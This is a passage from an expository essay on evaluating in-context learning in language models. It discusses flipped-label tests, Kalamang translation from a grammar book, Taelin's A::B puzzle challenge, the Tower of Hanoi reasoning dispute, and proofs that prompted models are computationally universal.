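A better test replaces the correct labels with a consistent new rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label in the examples, so that positive reviews were labelled negative and negative reviews positive. They still scored answers by the labels' ordinary meaning, so a model that learned the new rule would score well below 50%. Averaged over several two-label tasks, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it gave the flipped answer about 77.5% of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell no further than chance.

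In another experiment, the labels were "foo" and "bar", which give no clue to their meaning. Large models did nearly as well as with ordinary labels, so they must have worked out from the examples what each word stood for. But the models could already tell a favourable review from a hostile one. The examples called up that skill and taught them only which label to use for each kind of review.

Later studies have complicated the claim that only large models can adopt flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave open models with 1 to 12 billion weights up to eight examples. On one set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B got 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, which is about chance, so it had neither kept the old rule nor adopted the new one. However, the prompt still included an instruction to classify each review's sentiment as positive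 or negative, which contradicted the flipped examples. Eight examples is also few compared with the 16 per label that Wei's team used. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model did adopt flipped labels for financial news, but only with substantially more examples than it needed to adopt a persona.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even some very small models, with little more than a billion weights, learned to follow flipped labels on tasks where the answer depends on a text in the prompt. But *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that when the researchers swapped "Yes" and "No" on a task about whether a route returns to its start, examples alone worked badly and fine-tuning worked much better. A tester who tried only examples would therefore have underestimated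 what the model could do with further training.

### Learning a language from a book

Flipped labels give new names to familiar categories, so testing whether a prompt can teach more than that requires material the model doesn't already know. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used Kalamang, a Papuan language with almost no text online, for a test called Machine Translation from One Book. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the materials include a grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences with translations.

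The results looked as if a model had learned a language from a textbook. According to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), a model reached 45.8 in the original test of translation into Kalamang on chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap in short strings of letters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the whole grammar, later reached 59.1 and beat the score of a person who was not fluent in Kalamang.

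In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) asked which part of the book improved translation. They gave a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the book's example translations and its grammar explanations separately. They scored the results with chrF++, which also takes word order into account.

| Kalamang material in the prompt | Score into Kalamang | Score into English | Length in tokens |
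|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Grammar explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Example translations from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| Five similar examples for each word to translate | 38.9 | 33.4 | 800 |

The example translations make up less than a fifth of the book, but they did as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because the share of the test's words that appeared in a prompt predicted that prompt's score well. This may also be why the explanations alone doubled the score, since they presumably mention many Kalamang words. The short prompt in the last row has less than 1% as much text as the whole book, but it scored higher for translation into Kalamang.

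These examples taught the model something, because it knew almost no Kalamang and a better instruction could not have supplied the missing words. But it seems to have relied more on the book's translated examples than on its explanations of grammar. Grammatical information was more useful for recognising a genuine Kalamang sentence among scrambled ones, and the best prompt for that task combined the examples with a summary of the language's main features.

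In a follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern with a newer but small model, Qwen3-4B. They trained it to translate other languages using dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages in the prompt, then tested it on Kalamang, which they had kept out of the training. With all three kinds of material, the model scored 34.6 when translating into Kalamang. When they left one kind out of both training and testing, it scored 33.2 without grammar passages, 27.3 without example sentences and 26.3 without dictionary entries.

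Before this training, Qwen3-4B scored only 25.6 with the full prompt. The training contained no Kalamang, so the nine-point gain came from the model getting better at using such material. The credit is hard to divide because the people who wrote the dictionary and sentences supplied the knowledge, but the model's ability determined how much it could do with that knowledge.

### Learning new rules from a prompt

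In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger models on a wider range of new material. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on documents in the prompt, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone system. A model without the documents solved less than 1% of the tasks. With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Nearly all of these successes must have depended on what the models learned from the documents.

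The totals are low partly because the marking is strict. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the response meets every criterion, and tasks have about 17 criteria on average. A model that met each of 17 criteria 92% of the time, independently, would solve only 24% of tasks (0.92¹⁷). GPT-5.1 is also well behind today's best models, so we can't use these scores to judge what GPT-6.2 Astra can learn from a manual.

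A model can also get an answer right by copying a similar example, without learning the rule behind it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which copying and applying the rule give different answers. One prompt teaches these word endings:

- "small" adds *-il*, and "big" adds *-or*
- "one" adds *-um*, and "many" adds *-nak*
- "small one gib" is *gib-il-um*, "small many vok" is *vok-il-nak*, and "big one zud" is *zud-or-um*

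The model then has to give the form for "big many wug". Following the rules gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the endings of the nearest example, "big one zud", gives *wug-or-um*. The endings change with every prompt, so the model can't have memorised them in training.

Of 17 open models, eight clearly favoured the correct form, six favoured the copied one, and three fell in between. Size alone didn't determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rules. Yang and colleagues then trained another small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, further on text that included 3% similar exercises. It went from almost never producing the correct form to nearly always doing so. When they trained larger models on such exercises, the benefit generally didn't extend to other tasks that involve combining rules. A model may therefore learn well from one kind of prompt and badly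 from another, so a tester can't assume that a model that succeeds with invented word endings will also succeed with an invented legal code.

### When good examples lower the score

Examples can also lower a reasoning model's accuracy. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models high-quality worked solutions to similar problems before testing them. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for high school students, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The drop was smaller on a set of difficult science questions. All five models did worse, including one with 32 billion weights.

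Sometimes the models treated the new problem as if it were the worked example. One problem was to find ways to fill a row of chairs so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The worked example had involved forbidden pairs, and the model wrongly ruled out any two people sitting next to each other. It had copied the example's restriction instead of its method for listing forbidden arrangements.

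The examples contained useful information. Wang and colleagues had the model compare the example problem with the new one, note which ideas would carry over, and then solve the new problem without the example in view. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% on AIME 2025 with this procedure, up from 34.0% when it answered directly. The reasoning model o1-mini gained only 2.7 points.

Long reasoning may make examples less effective. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) found that models generally learned less from examples as the text between the examples and the answer got longer, even when that text was filler. Moving the reasoning in front of the examples improved performance substantially. Reasoning models normally write a lot before they answer, so this could be one reason examples help them less.

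Clutter in examples seems to hurt stronger models less. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added distracting statements to eight correct examples of logical reasoning and shuffled their premises. On the hardest problems, scores fell by 9.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, while stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of their scores with clean examples.

Anyone looking for a model's best performance should therefore test it both with and without examples. (Choosing the examples by trial is a form of prompt search, which has problems of its own.)

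### Changing what the examples teach

A tester can find out what examples contribute by changing the rule they show, keeping their format, and checking whether the model's answers follow the new rule. If the task is to join the last letters of four names, a normal example would turn "Anna, Bob, Carl, Dora" into "abla". The tester rewrites every example to use the second letters, so the same names give "noao", and removes any instruction that mentions last letters. If the model then joins the second letters of new names, it has picked up the rule from the examples. If it still joins the last letters, it has probably recognised a familiar task and ignored the rule in the examples.

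The size of the effect is

P(new-rule answer | altered examples) − P(new-rule answer | original examples)

For text-davinci-002 with flipped labels, the difference is 77.5% − 9.7%, or about 68 points. For Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews, it is 52.6% − 7.5%, or about 45 points. But Llama's 52.6% is close to chance, so the altered examples had disrupted its usual answers without teaching it the new rule. A tester should count the rule as learned only if the model follows it much more often than chance.

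The new rule has to be consistent, since random labels give the model nothing to learn. It shouldn't contradict the instruction, as it did in Krishna Kumar's prompts. Invented labels or word endings are better than familiar words with reversed meanings, because they don't require the model to override what it learned in training. On some questions, applying the rule should give a different answer from copying the nearest example, as in the test by Yang and colleagues.

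A clear result shows that the model can learn from examples, but it doesn't show that the model needed the original ones. Text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels, but it may have been able to classify reviews without any examples. The tester therefore also needs to score the model with a good instruction and no examples. If that score is low, the score with examples is high, and the answers change when the examples do, the examples probably taught the model something it needed.

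For MultiArith, part of this comparison exists. Adding "Let's think step by step", without any examples, raised text-davinci-002's score by 61 points, while eight worked examples raised it by 75. The model could evidently do that much without being taught. Changing the method in the examples while keeping their layout would help show whether the other 14 points came from what the examples taught about arithmetic or from how they set out the working.

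## What it shows when a model is given the algorithm

A prompt can give worked examples and leave the model to infer the method, or it can state the method so that the model only has to follow it. Suppose a model fails at long division until someone pastes the schoolbook procedure into the prompt, and then gets every answer right. The model has divided the numbers, just as a child who learned the steps from a teacher has, but the right answers don't show that either could have invented long division.

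Whether this counts as solving the problem therefore depends on what the problem was. It helps to separate three abilities:

- finding a procedure that solves the problem
- following a procedure correctly for at least a few steps
- following it for hundreds or thousands of steps without a mistake

A single score can depend on all three, and several public disputes about language models arose because people mistook a failure of one for a failure of another.

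### The A::B challenge

In April 2024, the programmer Victor Taelin posted "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve" on Twitter. He used "GPTs" to mean all models built on the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and most of its rivals. The prediction-market page *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* quotes his post, in which he wrote that most children could learn the puzzle and solve it in a minute. He took the models' failure as proof that they could not reason at all outside their training data.

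Taelin's prompt, *GPTs dumb*, introduces four symbols: `A#`, `#A`, `B#` and `#B`. Whenever two neighbours have their # signs facing each other, the solver rewrites them:

- `A# #A` disappears
- `B# #B` disappears
- `A# #B` becomes `#B A#`
- `B# #A` becomes `#A B#`

The prompt works through one example, `B# A# #B #A B#`:

1. `A# #B` becomes `#B A#`, which gives `B# #B A# #A B#`.
2. `B# #B` disappears, which leaves `A# #A B#`.
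3. `A# #A` disappears, which leaves `B#`.

These rules are already an algorithm, because anyone who can keep matching pairs of symbols to rules until no rule applies will get the answer. A model that failed with this prompt therefore failed to follow a procedure it already had.

The prompt leaves out a quicker method. A symbols and B symbols pass through each other, changing only their order, so a solver can pair off each `A#` with a later `#A`, and each `B#` with a later `#B`, as if matching brackets. The answer is whatever remains, with the symbols that start with # written first. In the example, this removes everything except the last `B#`. Noticing this shortcut would mean finding a procedure, which the challenge never required.

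Taelin's first puzzle had seven symbols, and he soon conceded that models could solve puzzles of that length. (He pointed out that there are only about 16,000 of them, so a prompt could list every answer.) Taelin's *A::B Prompting Challenge* then offered $10,000 for a prompt that solved random 12-symbol problems at least 90% of the time, which meant 45 out of 50. The terms were generous:

- The prompt could contain anything, including code and worked examples, up to 8,000 tokens.
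- The model could write up to 32,000 tokens of working in a single reply.
- Entrants could choose any public transformer model, but could not fine-tune it or let it run code or use the internet.

A 12-symbol problem takes six rewrites on average and never more than 36. Taelin conceded that somebody might win, but insisted that no GPT would ever solve a 20-symbol problem without running code.

Entrants beat the challenge within 48 hours. According to XAGI Labs' *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, the best models initially solved only about 10% of the problems, but solved more than 90% with the new prompts. A commenter on the prediction-market page reported that the solution used Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and another called the prompt "comically long and verbose".

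Taelin added a $2,500 prize for the cheapest prompt that could solve at least 10 of 12 problems. The winner, choltha, first worked hard on Claude 3 Sonnet, a cheaper model than Opus. Sonnet sometimes solved a problem but made too many mistakes, and no change to the prompt got it to 10 out of 12. Another commenter, mateon1, wrote the rules as a Python program and told the model to act as a computer running it. Two weaker open models, both versions of Mixtral, kept rewriting pairs that no rule covers, such as `A# A#`.

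Neither of these was a controlled comparison, and mateon1 had put the prompt together in ten minutes without trying it on a stronger model. But they suggest that the winning results depended on the model as well as the prompt, since a model has to be good enough to follow the procedure a prompt supplies.

One entry solved 8 of the 12 problems, and three of its four failures happened because the reply reached its 4,096-token limit, not because of the rules.

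By the best-prompt standard, Taelin was wrong about 12-symbol problems when he offered the prize, because the models that solved them already existed. The result is less clear by the no-help standard. That standard would exclude a long prompt written for this one puzzle, but the puzzle's rules are already a complete method, so the winning prompt can't have supplied a missing one. The extra text mostly had to help the model apply the rules it already had more reliably. The prediction market's test was closer to the no-help standard. GPT-5 would get Taelin's original prompt with only the puzzle changed, and the new puzzle would have at least 20 symbols.

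Taelin seems to have been wrong in his larger worry that a model unable to carry out long symbolic procedures could never prove hard theorems, now that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture.

### Procedures for arithmetic and planning

Researchers had tried supplying algorithms well before Taelin's contest. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022), Zhou, Nova and colleagues wrote detailed arithmetic procedures into the prompt, which they called algorithmic prompting. They taught a model several procedures at once, showed it how to combine them, and had it use them as tools in larger problems. Compared with the best earlier prompts, errors fell about tenfold on long parity problems, ninefold on addition, fivefold on multiplication and twofold on subtraction.

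The parity result shows that a tester who prompts a model only with examples can miss what it can do with written-out instructions. Gwern had found that GPT-3's answers to a parity problem stayed at 50:50 however many examples it saw. Zhou's team used a different setup, so their result doesn't show that Gwern was wrong about GPT-3.

Arithmetic suits this approach because each step determines the next, which is often not true of planning problems. *Chain of Thoughtlessness* (2024) tested GPT-4 and another leading model on Blocks World, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The prompts ranged from general advice about planning to a procedure for one narrow kind of stacking problem. Only the narrow prompts helped much, and the benefit shrank as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. The paper concluded that chain-of-thought prompts work only when a model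 can do "straightforward pattern matching between the example and the problem".

A stacking procedure should work for any number of blocks, so a model that follows it should be able to handle taller stacks. GPT-4's lower scores on taller stacks are evidence that it was often copying the pattern of the examples. They aren't conclusive, because taller stacks also need more moves, and each move is another chance to make a mistake. A tester would have to find where each attempt first went wrong, and whether the model was still following the procedure at that point.

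Some examples don't contain a procedure. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is to divide 8 by 8, subtract the result from 7 and multiply by 4. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) gave leading models worked examples of the game and found that their replies copied the style of the examples but often failed to reach 24. There are up to 48 possible first moves (12 ordered pairs of numbers times four operations). A worked example shows steps that succeeded, but not how to choose them or what to do after a wrong step, so the model still has to search.

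Newer models do much better at stacking blocks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeed on such tasks. One hypothesis in the paper is that Gemini 3.0 Pro searches in its chain of thought, working down through a tower to find which blocks are in the way. If so, the model now supplies the procedure that researchers once had to put in the prompt.

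### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute over supplied algorithms began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

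The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved small towers and began to fail at seven or eight disks. With more disks, their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Shojaee's team then added an algorithm to the prompt:

1. Move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the other disks from the spare peg to the target peg.

Steps 1 and 3 are smaller versions of the original problem, so the solver applies the same algorithm to them, and so on down to a single disk. Accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because carrying out a known method should take far less computation than devising one. They saw it as a sign that the models were bad at following logical steps.

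Another explanation is that the models already knew the algorithm. The puzzle is famous, and models could often make dozens of correct moves without help. If a model makes mistakes because the sequence is long, giving it a method it already knows won't fix that. If so, the experiment showed that the models didn't fail for lack of the procedure, but left open whether they were bad at following it in general or only at following it for long.

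Shojaee's team answered this by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. Red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a line with one empty space between them, and must swap places by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. Supplying an algorithm didn't help with this puzzle either.

The algorithm supplied for Checker Jumping was much less useful. It is a search procedure in which the solver goes along the board, tries every possible move, and backs up whenever it gets stuck. It doesn't specify which move is right, so the model still had to do most of the work of finding a solution. This test therefore can't show what happens when a model "only needs to execute" an unfamiliar method.

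### Did the models run out of room?

Critics of the Apple paper first blamed the length of the answers. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. A complete answer for 15 disks would need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the limits of 64,000 and 100,000 that Lawsen considered. Some models also stopped early on purpose, and one wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

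Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics, but the result is still good evidence that the models knew a method. They may only have remembered it, since programs for the puzzle appear in many textbooks.

But the limit can't explain why accuracy collapsed so early. An answer for eight disks has 255 moves and needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted that most models collapsed well before reaching the limit, and argued that they were choosing to stop. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 moves. If a model had only cut its list short, the moves it did list would be correct, so wrong moves this early suggest mistakes in carrying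 out the method.

Lawsen was right about some of the larger puzzles. The Apple team removed Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks from the revised version of its paper. It also removed the largest versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, which, as Lawsen had pointed out, could not be solved with the boat provided.

The two sides also disagreed about the use of programs. Shojaee and colleagues banned tools because they wanted to test reasoning, just as a teacher may ban software from an exam on integration. That is reasonable if the claim is about what the model can work out in its own text. But someone using a coding agent such as Codex would have it write and run a program, so the early collapse would hardly matter by the ordinary-use standard.

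### How small errors add up

A model can look as if it has lost an ability when it has only made one small mistake in a long sequence. If it gets each move right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, its chance of getting n moves right in a row is pⁿ. This gives the following chances for the Tower of Hanoi:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes if p = 99% | Chance of no mistakes if p = 99.9% |
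|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If p is 99%, the model would seem to collapse between five and ten disks, even though it was equally good at every move. Its first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average, roughly where the models Apple tested went wrong with 10 disks. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before the fiftieth with 12.

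*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in which a model doesn't have to find a method or know any facts. The prompt contains a dictionary of common words, each with a number. The model then receives a list of these words and has to keep a running total of their numbers. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total after both is 7.

In one version, the model received one word at a time and had to reply with the new total, without writing any reasoning. Most models were almost perfect on the first word. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this version, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 words without an error.

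The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha's team edited the earlier part of the conversation to contain more or fewer wrong totals. Models made more mistakes when more of their own past answers were wrong. This happened with larger models too, but not with reasoning versions of Qwen3, perhaps because they worked out each new answer without referring to the old ones.

The researchers then gave models the whole list at once and let them reason. They looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

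| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

All four models had the same instructions and could presumably look up a word and add two small numbers, so they differed mostly in how long they could keep going. By comparison, a 20-symbol A::B problem needs at most 100 rewrites. But adding is easier to manage, because a model can group the numbers in any order, while each A::B rewrite depends on the ones before it.

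Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in Apple's study failed in the same way, since those models began by following a correct plan. Their experiment used a different task, so it can't prove this, but it shows that a model can fail a long problem even when it doesn't have to work out how to solve it.

### A million moves without an error

If the task is hard only because it is long, dividing it into short pieces should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) with a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI, make one move per request.

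Each request contained the positions of the disks, the previous move and a simple rule:

- If the previous move wasn't of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it was, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

With two disks on the left peg, for example, the smaller disk first moves clockwise to the middle peg. The larger disk can then legally move only to the right peg, and the smaller disk moves clockwise again to land on top of it.

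This rule is much easier to follow than the algorithm in the Apple paper, because the solver needs to know only the current position and the last move, not which parts of which smaller problems are still unfinished. So "giving a model the algorithm" can mean very different amounts of help, even for the same puzzle.

The software sent each request at least three times and accepted a move when it was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out replies that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more likely to contain mistakes. If the model is right with probability p and all its mistakes go to one wrong answer, the chance that the vote picks the right move is

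1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the lead required. Suppose p is 99.9%, close to what the team measured for short replies. Without voting, the model would have practically no chance of getting through a million moves. A lead of two gives it about a 35% chance, and a lead of three about 99.9%. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

One move needed 18 rounds of voting. In some replies, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The correct move eventually won, but voting would have chosen the wrong move if most replies had contained the same mistake.

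In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the optimal strategy for Checker Jumping, which the Apple team had not done, and asked for one move at a time. Most moves were easy, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of choosing correctly to about 23%.

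Success didn't depend only on the number of moves a puzzle required. With voting, GPT-5.2 on low reasoning effort solved 96% of puzzles with 16 checkers of each colour but none with 15, which take fewer moves. The hard moves also mostly differed between models, so they seem to reflect quirks of the models more than the puzzle. When Pushkin and Abbé had GPT-5.2 plan eight moves ahead wherever its votes disagreed, and combined plans made from neighbouring positions, it solved every puzzle of both sizes.

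Meyerson's result shows that GPT-4.1 mini could very reliably follow a clear rule for one move. It doesn't show that the model could keep going for a million moves, because each reply contained at most one move. People chose the rule and divided up the task, and software passed the position along and counted the votes. If the harness counts as part of the prompt, the best-prompt standard would credit the model with solving the puzzle, but it is more accurate to credit the whole system.

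The team also ran a small experiment in which the model chose how to divide the task. GPT-4.1 mini had to multiply two large numbers by breaking the problem into simpler ones, with votes on both the division and the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit ones. The model deserves more of the credit here, although people still designed the process.

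### How newer models do

Models released after the Apple paper can solve larger towers without such elaborate help. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5 mini alone solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size, and a system of agents built around it solved 91%. The paper presents these results as evidence against the claim that language models can't solve towers of more than six disks.

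The problem of length hasn't gone away completely. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, and reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi once a solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of. These models are all older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the collapse probably now comes at longer solutions. Models that can run code can also get around the problem, as the Duke team's agent did when it wrote its own simulator for an ARC-AGI-3 game.

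### Which ability each result measures

The main results differ in where the procedure came from, and so in which ability they tested:

| Result | Source of the procedure | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|
| Taelin's 12-symbol contest | The puzzle's rules and the entrant's prompt | Following a procedure, usually for a few steps |
| Zhou and colleagues on arithmetic | The prompt | Following a procedure |
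| *Chain of Thoughtlessness* on stacking blocks | The prompt and its examples | Following a procedure, and applying it to larger problems |
| Shojaee and colleagues on the Tower of Hanoi | The prompt, and probably also training | Following a procedure for long |
| Shojaee and colleagues on Checker Jumping | A general search method in the prompt | Finding the right moves and keeping track for long |
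| Lawsen's 15-disk programs | The model | Finding a procedure, or remembering one |
| Sinha and colleagues on running totals | The prompt | Following a procedure for long |
| Meyerson and colleagues on 20 disks | The prompt | Following a procedure for one step, with software providing the length |

Only Lawsen's programs come close to testing whether a model can find a procedure by itself, but they used one of the most familiar puzzles in computer science. Neither the collapse reported in the Apple paper nor the million-move success is good evidence about whether a model could work out a method for a puzzle it had never seen.

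The abilities aren't always easy to separate. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* notes that a traditional planning program can make a plan before carrying it out, while a language model often does both in the same text. In the Game of 24, for example, each calculation is also a guess about which path will lead to 24.

A tester can still learn a lot by changing one thing at a time. To find out whether a model can follow a method, the tester can supply the method and ask for a single step, then ask for the whole solution to see whether the model can keep following it. To test whether the model can find a method itself, the tester has to leave the method out and use an unfamiliar puzzle, preferably a short one, so that a late mistake doesn't hide that the model found a good method. For long puzzles, letting the model answer with a program serves the same purpose.

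The no-help standard mostly concerns a model's ability to find a method, which it doesn't need when it is given an algorithm. A company that already has a procedure for checking invoices needs only the other two abilities, and should test the model on a batch as long as the ones it will process.

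## Whether an unlimited prompt makes the standard empty

A prompt long enough to hold an algorithm may also be long enough to hold the answers. If the prompt's writer knows the test questions in advance, they can list each one with its answer, and any model that can find the right line will get full marks. Under a literal reading of the best-prompt standard, that model counts as able to do the task.

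Computer scientists have proved that some ordinary language models can carry out any computation, given a suitable prompt and unlimited memory and time. If all of these models "can" therefore do whatever a computer can, the standard doesn't help tell them apart.

### Listing the answers

Taelin's A::B puzzle shows when a list of answers is possible. Each place in a puzzle holds one of four symbols, so the number of different puzzles is

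4⁷ = 16,384 for seven symbols

4¹² = 16,777,216 for twelve symbols

If each symbol takes one token and each line of the list gives a puzzle and its answer, the seven-symbol list takes at most about 230,000 tokens (14 × 16,384). That is far more than the 8,000 tokens Taelin allowed in his contest, but it fits in a context window of a million tokens. The twelve-symbol list could take about 400 million tokens, which is too long for any of today's leading models.

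If its prompt included the seven-symbol list, a model could answer every puzzle without applying any rules. Its success would show that it can find a matching line in a long text, which a word processor's search function can also do.

Success on random twelve-symbol puzzles means more. An 8,000-token prompt has room for about 333 lines of the list, or 0.002% of the puzzles. Copying out each puzzle unchanged, which is correct when no rule applies, would be right only 0.3% of the time. Both methods fall far short of the 90% that entrants needed. So when a prompt got a model past 90%, the model must have worked out most of the answers, although the prompt gave it the rules.

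So we have to compare the number of problems with how much the prompt can hold. If the prompt can be any length, even the twelve-symbol list fits, and success on those puzzles no longer shows that the model worked anything out.

It also matters whether the same prompt has to work for every problem. If the prompt can change with each problem, the standard is almost always met, because each prompt can contain the answer to its own problem. Requiring one prompt to work for every problem is much harder to meet when the problems far outnumber the lines that fit in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin let the prompt vary with the problem, so their account needs a separate test for copying.

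### Language models as universal computers

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that moves along an endless tape one square at a time, following a finite list of rules about what to write and where to go next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists widely accept, for any procedure a computer can carry out, there is a Turing machine that can carry it out too. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that machine. A language model that can imitate a universal machine can therefore, in principle, run any program.

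Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed this for Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model. He chose a universal machine with only 15 states and two tape symbols, and wrote a prompt for each state. The prompt for state A, for example, amounts to this:

- If the tape shows 0, leave it, move right and go to state B.
- If the tape shows 1, leave it, move right and stay in state A.

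At each step, simple software put the current symbol into the prompt, and the model replied with the right action. The software then updated a memory outside the model and fetched the next prompt. Only 29 different cases could come up, so Schuurmans checked them all, and the model got every one right. Since he had set it to always give the same output for the same prompt, it would never make a mistake, however long the computation.

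The external memory was essential because a model that can read only a limited amount of text can't otherwise carry out every algorithm on inputs of any length. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, replaced the memory with the text itself. Their model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, read two symbols near the start of a long text, added its output to the end, then moved along one symbol and repeated the process. Its system prompt listed 2,027 rules, and it applied all of them correctly.

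Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, designed a transformer on paper instead of testing an existing one. Its prompt is a program of very simple instructions, such as "move left", "write 1" and "if this square is 0, jump to instruction 12". For every function that a computer can calculate, some finite prompt makes this one transformer calculate it for every input. The prompt can't be a list of answers, because there can be infinitely many inputs.

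The results rest on different assumptions:

| Work | Model | Memory | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuurmans | Flan-U-PaLM 540B | An unlimited store outside the model | The same prompt always gives the same output, and software reads and updates the store |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | An unlimited text that the model reads and extends | The same prompt always gives the same output, and the model reads from the front of the text instead of continuing from the end |
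| Qiu and colleagues | A transformer designed for the proof | An unlimited chain of thought | Exact arithmetic, and a simplified way of choosing which earlier tokens to use |

### What universality leaves out

These proofs require very little of the model at each step. Schuurmans could not get Flan-U-PaLM to follow if-then-else instructions reliably, so he rewrote the rules to avoid them. A model can evidently have that weakness and still be universal. The 2024 paper on Gemini even proves that a suitable 4-gram model is enough. Such a model chooses each word by looking up the previous three in a table, and nobody would say it can do mathematics.

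Running a better language model is also a computation. In principle, someone could give Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, a 2026 model, with instructions for using them, and Gemini would eventually produce Fable's answers. If the best-prompt standard has no limits, Gemini can therefore do everything Fable can.

"Eventually" could be a very long time. In the method used with Gemini, moving one square to the right on a tape of n symbols usually takes

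n(n − 1)² + 3n

requests to the model. For a tape of 100 symbols, that is 980,400 requests for a single step. The transformer designed by Qiu's team is much more efficient. If a computation takes a Turing machine t steps, this transformer can do it with a chain of thought whose length is at most roughly proportional to t log t. But nobody has shown that an existing model can do this.

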